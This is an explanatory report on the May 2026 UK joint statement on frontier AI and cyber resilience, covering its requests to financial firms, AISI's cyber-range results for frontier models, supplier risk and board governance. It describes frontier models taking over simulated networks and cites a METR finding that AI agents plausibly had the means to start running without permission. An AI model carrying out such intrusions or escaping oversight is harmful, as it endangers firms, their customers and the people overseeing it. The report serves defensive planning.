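# What the May 2026 UK Treasury, Bank of England and FCA statement on frontier AI and cyber resilience asks of firms

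## The statement of 15 May 2026 and the terms it uses

On 15 May 2026, HM Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published a joint statement on frontier AI models and cyber resilience. Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Cyber resilience is a firm's ability to withstand attacks on its computer systems and to recover from those that succeed. The statement is about 600 words long and is addressed to the financial firms that the authorities regulate. The FCA published the text on its website, and the Bank of England published the same text as *The Bank, FCA and HM Treasury joint statement on Frontier AI models* (2026).

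The authorities begin by warning that, in their judgement, the cyber capabilities of current frontier AI models already exceed "what a skilled practitioner could achieve", and that the models work faster, on a larger scale and at lower cost. They expect the risk to grow as more advanced models arrive, and say firms that have neglected the basics of cyber security are likely to become steadily more exposed.

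The authorities then say it is "essential" that firms can protect their systems and detect, contain and respond to attacks. They name five areas in which firms should be taking active steps: governance and strategy (including investment and insurance), vulnerabilities, third parties, protection, and response and recovery. They set no deadlines or targets. In a footnote, they explain that they do not intend the statement to introduce new expectations, only to bring together and reinforce existing messages.

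### The authorities and the firms they address

The Bank of England is the UK's central bank, responsible for the stability of the financial system. Its Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) supervises banks and insurers. The Bank also supervises financial market infrastructures (FMIs), such as payment systems, clearing houses and securities depositories, on which other firms depend. Its Financial Policy Committee looks for risks to the system as a whole. The FCA supervises how firms treat their customers and behave in markets, and it is the only financial supervisor for many smaller firms. Both the PRA and the FCA supervise large banks.

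HM Treasury is the finance ministry and does not supervise individual firms. In a July letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee, Andrew Bailey, the Bank's Governor, explained that the Treasury is on the statement because it is the lead government department for the resilience of financial services, which the UK classes as critical national infrastructure (Bailey, 2026). The three bodies agreed collectively to issue the statement.

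The authorities warn that malicious use of frontier AI threatens the safety and soundness of firms, which is the PRA's responsibility; customers and market integrity, which are the FCA's; and financial stability, which is the Bank's.

The statement is addressed to "regulated firms and financial market infrastructures" (FMIs), and the authorities use "firms" for both. FMIs are included because other firms can do little without them. For example, when a customer of one bank pays a customer of another, the money moves through a payment system, and neither bank can complete the payment alone. The Bank of England (2025) told the Chancellor that FMIs support millions of transactions every day. In its annual report on supervising FMIs, the Bank says their resilience is crucial because of their many links with the rest of the financial system, at home and abroad.

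Descriptions of the statement's audience have varied. Insurance Journal's *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes it as "British companies", which is too broad. Bailey's letter lists banks, insurers and FMIs, which is narrower than the statement's wording, though natural for a Governor describing the firms that the Bank and the PRA supervise. The wording also covers investment managers and consumer lenders regulated only by the FCA. It does not cover a software company that sells to banks unless that company is itself regulated. The statement affects an unregulated supplier only indirectly, because the authorities ask firms to manage risks from their suppliers.

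### The terms, in one payment service

The statement has no glossary, but readers need to know about half a dozen terms to follow it. A bank whose customers send money through a phone app can serve as an example. The app relies on a database of accounts, programs that check the customer's identity and whether the account holds enough money, a connection to a payment system, and a fraud-screening service that the bank buys from an outside company. The bank's programmers also included some open-source software, which is code that anyone may read and reuse.

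A **vulnerability** is a flaw in software, configuration or access rights that an attacker could use. In the payment service, it might be a mistake in the login code that lets a stranger in without a password, a database left open to the internet, or the account of an employee who has changed jobs but can still approve payments.

An **exploit** is a working method of using a vulnerability to attack a system. The mistake in the login code can do no harm for years, but it becomes acutely dangerous once somebody works out which messages to send, and in what order, to get past the check.

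A **patch** is a software fix that removes a vulnerability. Remediation, the general word for removing vulnerabilities, usually means patching, though sometimes a configuration change is enough, as when the bank closes the open database. A faulty patch to the login code could lock out every customer, so the bank will want to test any patch before installing it. Some old systems will get no patch because their makers have stopped supporting them. The authorities explicitly mention these "end-of-life" systems.

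The **attack surface** is everything in a firm's systems that an attacker could reach and try to use. For the payment service, it includes the app, the login page, the link to the fraud-screening company and the accounts of staff who have access to the service. The bank reduces the attack surface when it switches off a server it no longer needs or removes an access right that nobody uses.

The term **frontier AI model** is harder to define because the models it covers change as the technology advances. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's technical authority on cyber security, uses "frontier AI" to mean the most advanced AI systems in development, according to Financial Institutions News' *Operational resilience group publishes frontier AI guidance* (2026). Baker McKenzie's *FCA reinforces supervisory expectations for frontier AI* (2026) defines it as "the most advanced general-purpose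 AI systems at the cutting edge of current capability". A bank that plans its defences around one named model will therefore find the plan out of date quite soon. Bailey made a similar point in July, when he said that Anthropic's Mythos was the first model to show its level of cyber capability but that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had since shown a step change as well.

A "general-purpose" model doesn't have to be built for hacking to pose a cyber risk. Bailey's letter links that risk to ordinary skills: reasoning, writing code, using tools, recovering from errors and persisting through a long task. A model with those skills can help a programmer repair the login code, and it can help an attacker find the mistake in it and write the exploit. The bank can use the same kind of model on its own systems, if it has access to one.

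The last two terms come from the UK's existing rules on operational resilience, which the authorities cite when they ask firms to act. An **important business service** is one whose disruption could cause intolerable harm to customers or threaten markets, the firm or financial stability. For our bank, sending payments would count, but the app page that shows the nearest branch would not.

An **impact tolerance** is the most disruption to an important business service that a firm has decided can be tolerated, and it always includes a length of time. A bank might decide that its customers can go without payments for some hours but that the service must work again before the day ends. The Financial Policy Committee has set a tolerance of this kind for the whole financial system. The Bank of England's *Operational resilience of the financial sector* records that the committee expects critical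 payments to go through on the day they fall due (the "value date"), even in a severe but plausible disruption.

Firms have to map what each important business service depends on and test whether they can keep within the tolerance. Oakes (2025), in *Keynote speech at the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group 2025 conference*, described the policies of the PRA and the FCA in these terms and added that similar Bank policies cover FMIs. The authorities assume that some disruptions will stop a service, so they ask about recovery as well as protection. For example, the bank needs a way to restore payments in time even if an attacker gets through the login page.

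### What firms should do, and what they should only consider

The authorities word some requests more strongly than others. They say firms "need to" take action on the risk in general. Within the five areas, they usually use "should", and in three places they soften it to "consider".

| Area | What firms "should" do | What firms "should consider" |
|---|---|---|
| All areas together | Plan for and mitigate the cyber risks of frontier AI (here the wording is "need to") | – |
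| Governance and strategy | Ensure that boards and senior managers understand the risks well enough; let investment and staffing reflect the threat, including the exposure from unsupported systems | Whether they have appropriate insurance |
| Vulnerabilities | Be able to sort, rank, assess and fix vulnerabilities faster, more often and in large numbers, with automation "where appropriate" | – |
| Third parties | Manage the risks from suppliers and open-source software; know which outside software and services their networks contain; be prepared to fix, at scale, vulnerabilities that third parties identify | – |
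| Protection | Use access management, network security and data protection to reduce the attack surface and to limit the likelihood and impact of attacks | Adopting automated and AI-enabled defences |
| Response and recovery | Be able to respond to disruption and recover from it quickly | The effective practices on cyber resilience of October 2025 (the wording is "read and consider") |

The bank with the payment app falls short of what the authorities ask if it cannot repair a serious flaw in its login code quickly. But if it looks at an AI tool that blocks suspicious logins automatically and decides, for good reasons, not to use it, it has done what "should consider" requires on a plain reading. Even where the wording is firm, the authorities do not say how many days "more quickly" means, or how much a board has to understand before its understanding is "sufficient". They also ask firms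 to fix vulnerabilities faster "while mitigating the operational risks from doing so", so a bank that rushes out an untested fix and takes down its own payment service has not met the request.

The general demand includes detection, but none of the five areas has detection as its heading, and the paragraphs under the headings never mention it directly. CQUEST, the questionnaire the Bank uses to gauge firms' cyber resilience, treats detection separately, in a list that runs from governance through "identify", "protect" and "detect" to "respond" and "recover". A firm that used the five headings as a checklist could easily fail to ask how soon it would notice an intruder in the payment service.

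The Financial Policy Committee endorsed the five areas in July 2026, according to UK Finance (2026), the trade body for banking and finance, in its summary of the Bank's Financial Stability Report.

### How the statement came about

The immediate cause of the statement was Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that the American company Anthropic announced in April 2026 but did not release to the public. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI models, judged it more capable of exploiting vulnerabilities than any model it had assessed before, but called the advance incremental. This account comes from *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI* (Black, 2026), a letter that the communications regulator Ofcom sent to operators of essential services on 21 April.

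Financial authorities had reacted even earlier. On 7 April the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the chair of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, called the heads of Wall Street banks to an urgent meeting in Washington, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Within a week the Bank of England had put Mythos on the agenda of the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG), according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Set to Discuss Anthropic’s Mythos With Banks* (2026).

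CMORG is the body in which British financial firms and authorities work together on resilience. The Bank says CMORG has about 25 members, made up of banks, insurers, FMIs, the financial authorities and the NCSC. One senior executive from the PRA and one from UK Finance co-chair it. Its members identify risks to the sector, develop remedies and share what they know. One of its partnerships, the Financial Services Cyber Collaboration Centre, helps coordinate the response when an incident may affect the sector.

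CMORG appears to have met twice to discuss Mythos, which would explain why some accounts give the date as April and Bailey's letter gives it as May. The first meeting took place on 22 April. James (2026), reporting for Reuters, quoted the co-chairs' conclusion that the industry "is prepared for these developments" and mentioned another meeting planned for early May with a broader range of participants. Bailey's description seems to match that second meeting. He wrote that in May CMORG brought together firms, authorities, the NCSC and AISI, and afterwards ran a webinar on reducing the risks of frontier AI. The webinar took place on 14 May, the day before the authorities published their statement.

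The tone changed in those three weeks. In April the co-chairs, one of them from the Bank, called the sector prepared. In May the Bank and the other authorities told firms that they needed to act and that some were becoming more exposed. The two positions are compatible if "prepared" mainly described the large institutions on CMORG, because the May statement went to every regulated firm, including many with far smaller security teams. But the April assessment came with no published evidence, so a board would be unwise to take comfort from it.

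The authorities said they would engage with industry on frontier AI through CMORG, and they asked firms to keep up with what CMORG and the NCSC publish. The NCSC supplies threat intelligence and technical expertise, coordinates at national level and writes guidance for organisations of every kind, but it does not supervise financial firms. The statement links to four pieces of NCSC guidance, on preparing for a wave of patches, why defenders need to be ready for frontier AI, the questions to ask before using AI models to find vulnerabilities, and vulnerability management in general.

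CMORG published its own guidance for firms on 4 June, with help from the NCSC. According to A&O Shearman's *CMORG guidance on frontier AI and cyber resilience* (2026), the guidance includes a timescale that the statement lacks: firms may have to cut the time they take to fix vulnerabilities from weeks to days, and in some cases to hours. The Bank describes the material that CMORG endorses as optional, and as neither regulatory rules nor supervisory expectations.

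Since then the Bank has set up another forum, the Systemic Resilience Council, where senior industry figures coordinate responses to risks that affect the whole financial system. It first met on 2 December 2026. According to Business Quarter's *Bank presses lenders to accelerate encryption upgrades* (2026), the Bank urged firms at the meeting to move faster towards encryption that can withstand quantum computers, a separate and costly upgrade that will compete with the work on frontier AI for money and staff.

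## How frontier AI changes the cyber threat to financial firms

The authorities' central claim is that current frontier models outdo skilled human practitioners on skill, speed, scale and cost. The best public evidence on skill and speed comes from AISI, which has tested the cyber abilities of AI models since 2023. There is less evidence on scale and cost, though more than there was in May.

### AISI's tests of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

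One of AISI's two main kinds of test is the capture-the-flag task, in which the model has to find a weakness in a target system and use it to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". AISI grades these tasks by the experience a person would need to solve them. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a "practitioner" task requires three to ten years in cyber security and an "expert" task requires ten or more. Mythos Preview solved expert tasks 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Before April 2025, no model could solve any of them.

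A cyber range is a simulated company network that an AI model has to take over from start to finish. AISI's range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten attempts, against 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It could not finish a second range, "Cooling Tower", which is meant to test attacks on industrial control systems.

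Those scores were soon out of date. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. An earlier report, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), put GPT-5.5 at 2 of 10. It added that Anthropic had expected rivals to need 6 to 18 months to catch up, but GPT-5.5 took a few weeks.

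*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) discusses some sceptics' argument that Anthropic exaggerated the danger of Mythos, because GPT-5.5 had similar scores. That may be fair criticism of how Anthropic presented its model, but banks now have two such models to worry about.

AISI also tracks the length of task a model can complete, measured by the time a human expert would take. In February 2026 it estimated that the length of cyber task the best models could complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. It is hard to say how much better, because the longest task in the set takes an expert 12 hours and only six take eight hours or more, all of which Mythos Preview solved on every attempt.

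The most striking result on speed comes from a single task. GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds to complete one of AISI's advanced reverse-engineering challenges (working out how a program works without its source code). A human expert needed about 12 hours, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026).

AISI put the cost of a full-length attempt at The Last Ones with Opus 4.6 at roughly $85, probably less than a specialist would charge for an hour. But Opus 4.6 got only about halfway on average, and an attacker has to pay for failed attempts too.

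The claim about skill is well supported for separate technical tasks, and for taking over a small, weakly defended network once someone has given the model access. It is less well supported for a complete attack on a real firm. AISI's spring ranges had no defenders and no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that it could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. The authorities left that qualification out of their statement, although the Bank included it in July.

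### Newer models and a harder range

AISI has since built harder ranges in consultation with the NCSC. The hardest, "Zero Energy", has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its designers did not plant a route for the attacker to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

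AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so the public would not get the same results from them. The results are still a large change from April, when the best model succeeded on a much easier network three times in ten.

The NCSC responded the same day in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), writing that the progress of frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". It advised IT teams to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

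### Which of the Governor's limits still hold

In his letter of 9 July, Bailey gave several reasons why the danger was not yet as great as the test scores might suggest. Success in a simulation did not show that a model could reliably attack a well-defended real target. The models were costly to use at scale, which could hold back criminals with little money. Developers also restricted the most powerful versions to trusted partners. He added that these limits might not last. Five months later, they have all weakened, some faster than others.

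Frontier AI's difficulty in attacking well-defended targets has lessened but still seems to persist in part. Bailey mentioned evidence that the most advanced models struggle to operate reliably, persistently and covertly in demanding real conditions. The Bank's July report cites a May study by METR, an independent research organisation, which found that AI agents inside the leading AI companies plausibly had the means to start running without permission, but could not do so robustly. METR did not test cyber attacks directly, so its study is only indirect evidence that well-defended targets remain difficult for AI to attack.

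Zero Energy shows that stronger controls alone do not stop the newest models. There is also some evidence from outside the laboratory. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had reached real-world systems during security evaluations over the summer, in most cases by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. Neither result shows that a model working alone could beat a bank whose security team is watching for it.

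Cost has largely stopped limiting attackers who use models somewhat behind the frontier. An attempt at The Last Ones, a cyber range, cost $85 with Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The last two are open-weight models, which anyone can download, change and run on their own machines. Both are less capable than the frontier models, and DeepSeek V4-Pro got noticeably less far through the range, but an attacker who can afford hundreds of attempts may not need a high success rate.

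By August, four publicly available closed models had solved The Last Ones, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by AISI and its American counterpart. The public versions have safeguards against misuse, but the Bank does not consider these fully reliable. Criminals can also try to use stolen accounts or obtain a leaked model.

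The same evaluation covered Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It solved The Last Ones once in ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, while the best American models averaged 28.5. On a test of writing exploits for known flaws in browser software, it never gained full control over what the target runs, the most serious outcome, which the best models achieved in about half the cases. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. Moonshot has since released the weights, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms, so nobody can now withdraw the model.

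AISI estimated in the summer that open-weight models trailed the closed frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Kimi K3 fits that estimate. In July it got about as far through The Last Ones as Opus 4.6, a model from February. AISI warned that open models might not repeat the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made. But if the gap stays about the same, criminals will be able to download a model comparable to GPT-6 Astra during 2027 and remove its safeguards. A firm planning a two-year security programme should assume that this will happen before the programme ends.

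### How an attack reaches customers, markets and the wider system

According to the statement, malicious use of these models threatens four things. The previous section's example of a bank with a payment app shows how an attack can reach each of them.

A threat to a bank's **safety and soundness** is a threat to its ability to stay in business. Thieves can take the bank's own money, and the bank also has to pay for repairs and compensation. In November the French group Crédit Mutuel Arkéa confirmed that attackers had stolen about €100 million. Colliander (2026), in *Cyberattackerna mot banker rusar*, reports that they got in through one of the bank's suppliers and took the money from the bank's own account, not from customers. Colliander does not link the theft to AI, so it shows how attackers can reach a bank's money through a supplier, but not how AI changes the threat.

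**Customers** suffer when they cannot pay their rent, or when someone steals their money or personal data. **Market integrity** depends on traders having fair access to accurate information. An intruder who reads about a takeover before it is public can trade on the news, and one who corrupts a price feed can mislead everyone who relies on it.

An attack threatens financial stability when its effects spread beyond the firm. If a bank stops sending payments, the firms waiting for that money may be unable to make their own. They may also hold back money from the bank because they can't tell how badly the attack has damaged it. The Bank of England warned in July that a severe incident could weaken confidence in the whole financial system, especially if nobody could judge its scale in real time.

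All of these routes existed before frontier AI. The NCSC judged in its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), that AI was unlikely to change what hostile actors want but "highly likely" to make them faster and more efficient and to let them operate on a larger scale. Scale probably matters most for financial stability, because the system can usually cope with one firm in trouble more easily than with ten.

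### Failure through shared suppliers

Suppose two banks each have a 1% chance of losing their fraud screening on a given day. If they use separate systems that fail independently, they will both lose it on about one day in 10,000. If they buy it from the same company, and the failures come from that company, they will both lose it on about one day in 100, which is what the Bank of England means by correlated disruption. Each bank's own risk is the same in both cases, so neither would notice the difference by looking only at itself.

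A supplier can disrupt its clients without being hacked. It might shut down its service as a precaution after finding a flaw, or its clients might all need help with the same patch on the same day. The Bank is also concerned about smaller suppliers, common software components, and the telecoms and energy companies on which finance depends. The rules for critical suppliers will cover only some of these.

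In June 2023, attackers exploited the file-transfer service MOVEit and hit hundreds of companies around the world. UK firms reported 49 cyber incidents to the FCA that month, the most in any month of the past five years.

At the end of August, Bailey wrote to the G20 finance ministers about the same concern as chair of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities internationally. He called frontier AI "the most immediate concern from a financial stability perspective", according to CIR Magazine's *Bailey warns G20 over AI cyber risk to markets*. He told firms and technology providers to prepare for severe scenarios in which many firms, or the technology they share, fail at the same time. He also warned that the risks "will not respect national borders" (Fitzgerald, 2026, *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*).

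### The Financial Policy Committee's three scenarios

In July the Financial Policy Committee set out three indicative scenarios for how the threat might develop. They depend on how much further the models improve, how quickly malicious actors get access to them, and how quickly firms adapt.

| Scenario | Models and attackers | Firms and suppliers | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best case | Models do not rapidly gain new offensive abilities, and existing ones do not spread quickly to attackers | They find and fix flaws faster than attackers can use them at scale | Constant patching, outages caused by the fixes, and reliance on a few AI companies |
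| Alternative | Models improve, but cannot reliably attack well-defended targets on their own | Large firms and major suppliers adapt, while others lag behind | A failure at a shared supplier, or in a sector such as telecoms, disrupts many firms at once |
| Worst case | Models improve rapidly at attack, and malicious actors soon get them through leaks or open-weight releases | They adapt too slowly, and the backlog of known but unfixed flaws rises sharply | A system-wide event that spreads through payments, trading, clearing and settlement |

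By December the best case looked unlikely, because it requires that models do not rapidly gain offensive capability, and the Zero Energy result is hard to reconcile with that. Events seem closest to the alternative scenario, in which large firms cope but problems come through suppliers and smaller institutions. Whether the worst case follows depends heavily on the size of firms' backlogs, which supervisors can ask about but outsiders mostly can't see.

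The committee expects attackers to have an advantage because they need only one overlooked weakness, while defenders have to deal with many more across their own systems and their suppliers'. Smaller firms may have simpler systems to protect, but they have fewer specialists and less money to spend on faster patching.

### Why a flood of flaws is a risk without an attacker

In every one of its scenarios, the committee expects firms to have to patch much more often. The early figures suggest why:

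- By 22 May Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to identify 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities in open-source software. It had reported 1,596 of them, about 7%, to the people who maintain the software.
- Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in one month, around 20 times its normal rate.
- Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products, covered 26 publicly recorded vulnerabilities in its May update. Its usual monthly number is below five, and it said that AI models had made most of the findings.

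These are also the best evidence for the statement's claim about scale, although defenders were using the models in each case. The fixes should leave everyone safer in the long run, but each one makes work for every firm that uses the software. Each firm has to find out whether the flaw affects it and which services depend on the faulty component, then test the patch and install it without breaking anything.

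Suppose that one patch in 500 causes an outage. A bank that installs 20 patches a month will have one about every two years. If it installs 400 a month and is just as careful as before, it will have one every five or six weeks. It may well be less careful, because its staff will have less time to test each patch. UK Finance (2026) also warned of "change fatigue" among the people doing the work.

If a bank installs patches more slowly to avoid outages, its backlog grows. A bank that can safely install 100 patches a month but receives 120 will be 240 behind after a year, and each missing patch leaves a known flaw that an attacker could look for. The Bank of England therefore regards the volume of flaws itself as a possible source of systemic risk, and has told firms to plan for it to last rather than treat it as a temporary surge.

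### What has happened since May

For several months, software makers issued patches at record rates, but nobody observed a comparable rise in attacks. This was still true in late September, and apparently still true on 3 November, when Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, launched the agency's annual review. Horne warned that cyber incidents might soon increase more sharply than ever before, as Martin reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). His reason was that attackers could now find and exploit, on a huge scale, weaknesses that organisations had tolerated for too long.

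Three weeks later the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that organisations in several sectors had suffered incidents involving AI-driven attack software, some of it originally written for authorised security testing. The NCSC blamed the easy availability of this software and "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell access to closed models without permission. This is fairly direct evidence that cost and access no longer hold attackers back as they did in July.

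It is unclear how to reconcile the two November messages. Reports of the autumn attacks may have reached the agency late, or the earlier remark may have meant only that attackers were not yet exploiting the newly discovered flaws in proportion to their number.

The figures for finance are consistent with this but are weaker evidence. Seers (2026) reported in *UK finance sector cyber incidents hit second-highest level in five years* that firms told the FCA of 38 cyber incidents in October. That was more than 50% above the previous peak, about 18 months earlier, and second only to the 49 reported in June 2023.

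The October figure counts reports, with no breakdown by cause or severity, so it doesn't measure AI attacks. Monthly numbers this small can jump because of one incident at a shared supplier, as they did with MOVEit, or because firms get better at noticing and reporting attacks. The higher total in 2023 came well before any model could finish even AISI's easier range. The October count is consistent with the authorities' warning, and a few more months at that level would be stronger evidence, but it would still be necessary to establish how the attackers had worked.

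The NCSC's finding involves AI directly, and it bears on the authorities' warning that firms that have neglected the basics will become steadily more exposed. The agency said that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". If so, established good practice, such as patching promptly and properly controlling passwords and access, would have stopped most of the attacks. In *Cyber chief* (2026), the NCSC blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving UK organisations exposed to AI that can uncover their longstanding weaknesses. A bank that put off replacing an old server may have avoided a breach for years because no skilled attacker had the time to look for weaknesses, but the delay is much riskier when looking costs a few dollars.

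There are two reasons to be cautious about this finding. The NCSC sees the attacks that organisations notice and report, so its sample is most likely to miss new or unusually stealthy methods. The finding also describes attackers who mostly used cheap models in the autumn of 2026. A week after the agency published it, AISI reported that the newest models could find their own way into a network with stronger controls and no planted route. Fixing the basics is the right place to start for a firm that has neglected them, and would have kept out most of this autumn's attackers, but it may not be enough against attackers who have a model like GPT-6 Astra next year.

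## What boards and senior managers should decide

No firm can remove every weakness at once. The authorities want boards and senior managers to decide which to deal with first, how much to spend and how much disruption to accept. They say both groups should have "sufficient understanding of frontier AI risks" to set the firm's direction and oversee its control functions, such as risk management and compliance.

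That purpose suggests that directors understand enough if they can decide how much risk to take and recognise a poor answer from an executive. They can do both without knowing how to write an exploit, but a director of the bank with the payment app does need to know what the payment service depends on, how quickly the bank can fix a serious flaw in it, and how soon criminals are likely to have models as good as today's best.

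This knowledge goes out of date quickly, as the change in AISI's results between April and December showed. Annual training is too infrequent, and a short update each quarter, plus another after any major change in AISI's or the NCSC's assessments, would be more suitable.

The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) argues that firms should stop treating cyber resilience as separate from AI governance. In many firms, one committee approves the firm's own uses of AI and another oversees security. Each could reasonably assume that the other is dealing with criminals who use AI, so the board should make one of them explicitly responsible.

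On 19 November 2026, the Bank, PRA and FCA published non-binding "effective practices" on AI and cyber risk. *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (Financial News, 2026) reports that they called cyber risk "no longer a purely technical issue" and described it as a core business risk and a responsibility of the firm's leaders. The same day, they issued draft guidance on how existing rules apply to cyber security. *Financial watchdogs urge banks to bolster cyber resilience* (Shepherd, 2026) reports that the draft is most relevant to firms supervised by both the PRA and the FCA, but that the authorities also want payment institutions, electronic money institutions and UK investment exchanges to read it.

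### How much risk to accept

Boards usually record the risk they will accept in a risk appetite statement. A statement such as "The bank has a low appetite for cyber risk" is too vague for a security team to act on. A specific limit is more useful because both the team and the board can tell when it has been broken. For example, a board could set a rule that no serious, known flaw in an internet-facing part of the payment service may stay unfixed for more than 48 hours (an illustrative figure) unless a named executive agrees.

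The board also needs to review limits it set before 2026. DAC Beachcroft, another law firm, warns that basic security that once seemed adequate "could quickly become insufficient". If the threat has grown and the bank's controls have not changed, the bank is taking more risk than before, even if the board never agreed to it.

Impact tolerances put a limit on disruption. BCLP notes that 2026 is the first full year in which firms must meet the PRA's and FCA's settled expectations on testing them. According to Regulation Tomorrow's (2025) summary of the authorities' October 2025 practices, the most mature firms consider the value and volume of what a disruption delays, as well as how long it lasts. Most of the examples came from large, complex firms, but a smaller bank can also consider value and volume.

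Suppose the bank sends 40,000 payments an hour on an ordinary day and 150,000 on payday. It decides it can tolerate a six-hour outage or 300,000 delayed payments, whichever comes first. On an ordinary day it would have the full six hours to recover, but on payday it would reach the payment limit in two. A bank that measured only time would plan for a six-hour recovery, which would be too slow on payday, when customers most need the service.

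### Who may order an emergency patch or a shutdown

The authorities warned in November that advanced AI could let attackers exploit a vulnerability within hours or days rather than weeks or months. A board that meets every two months cannot decide that quickly, and even an executive committee may take a day to assemble. The November practices therefore also cover faster reporting and decisions, and accepting that an urgent fix may interrupt a service. In practice, the board has to delegate these decisions before an incident.

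For the payment service, the delegation might look like this:

| Decision | Who can take it | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Install an emergency patch that will probably interrupt payments for less than an hour | The IT manager on duty | Tell the chief operating officer at once |
| Install one that will probably cause a longer interruption | The chief operating officer or a named deputy | The bank must still expect to stay within its impact tolerance |
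| Shut down payments because of a suspected intruder | The security manager on duty | Call the chief operating officer within 15 minutes |
| Keep payments running despite a suspected intruder | The chief executive or a named deputy | Record the reason and review it every hour |
| Leave a serious flaw open beyond the bank's own deadline | The senior manager accountable for the service | Set an expiry date and tell the board |

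In this arrangement, it takes more authority to keep a suspect service running than to stop it, because wrongly keeping it running can cost far more than wrongly stopping it. Suppose shutting down payments for an evening costs the bank £2 million, an intruder who reaches the account database costs it £30 million, and a prompt shutdown would prevent that whole £30 million loss. The bank should then shut down payments whenever the chance of a real intrusion is above about 7%, because 7% of £30 million is slightly more than £2 million.

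Few duty managers would stop a bank's payments at two in the morning over a 10% chance of an intruder, because the outage would be obvious and the bank might never learn whether there was one. The board can help by deciding how likely an intrusion must be before a manager stops payments, and by promising not to punish a manager who follows that rule and turns out to be wrong.

The threshold for a shutdown should be higher if the shutdown would do more harm. Some banks process payments for smaller firms, so UK Finance's warning about precautionary shutdowns of shared services applies to them as suppliers. Their boards should count clients' losses as well as the bank's own, and decide in advance who will call the clients, the payment system operator and the supervisors.

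Boards should give the same kind of advance approval to interruptions for urgent fixes. A 40-minute outage at three in the morning is well within a six-hour tolerance, and may be worth accepting to close a flaw that attackers are already using. If the board criticises IT staff for every interruption but never asks about flaws left open, the staff will learn to delay patches.

Delegating powers on paper is not enough, since the people who hold them may never have used them. FIN's *FCA publishes good practice examples from Cyber Coordination Group* reports that when senior managers take an active and sustained part in exercises, this "materially improves decision-making" during live incidents, as well as communication and confidence. FCA's *Cyber Coordination Group insights 2025* (2026) explains that the finding comes from discussions among members of a group of up to 140 firms, so it summarises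 experience rather than a measurement. Still, an exercise takes little time. The bank could give its executives two hours to deal with a breach at the fraud-screening company on payday, with the chief executive on a plane and unreachable.

### What the board should hear, and how often

In the November practices, the authorities expect boards to seek assurance that controls will work during an incident, as well as that they are well designed. A bank may have a sound policy of copying its account database every night, but the board still doesn't know whether staff can rebuild the payment service from the copy, how long it would take, or whether an intruder could delete the copy first. To find out, the bank has to attempt a restoration and time it.

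Boards can also use evidence from the Bank's CBEST scheme, in which specialists test a firm's defences using the methods of real attackers. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* describes gaps that these tests found in firms and FMIs, some of them "foundational". UK Finance says the Bank is considering AI scenarios for CBEST in which firms have less time to respond and several are in trouble at once. A board should not rely much on its last test if that test assumed defenders would have several days to respond.

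Many listed companies now have another reason to collect this evidence. For financial years starting in 2026 or later, boards declare under Provision 29 of the UK Corporate Governance Code whether their material controls were effective at the balance sheet date, or explain why they have not. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which maintains the code, expects many companies to count at least one cyber control as material. The FRC's *Provision 29 Mythbuster* stresses that the declaration does not guarantee protection against an attack and that "point-in-time assurance does not imply enduring protection". A declaration for December 2026 will therefore be weak evidence about a bank's defences in the summer of 2027, by which time attackers may have better models.

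Our bank's board might receive a two-page report each month and discuss it fully every quarter. For each important business service, the report would give:

- the serious flaws that remain open, how long they have been open and whether an attacker could reach them from the internet;
- the unsupported systems on which the service depends;
- the date and result of the last timed recovery, compared with the impact tolerance;
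- every exception to the board's limits, with its owner and expiry date.

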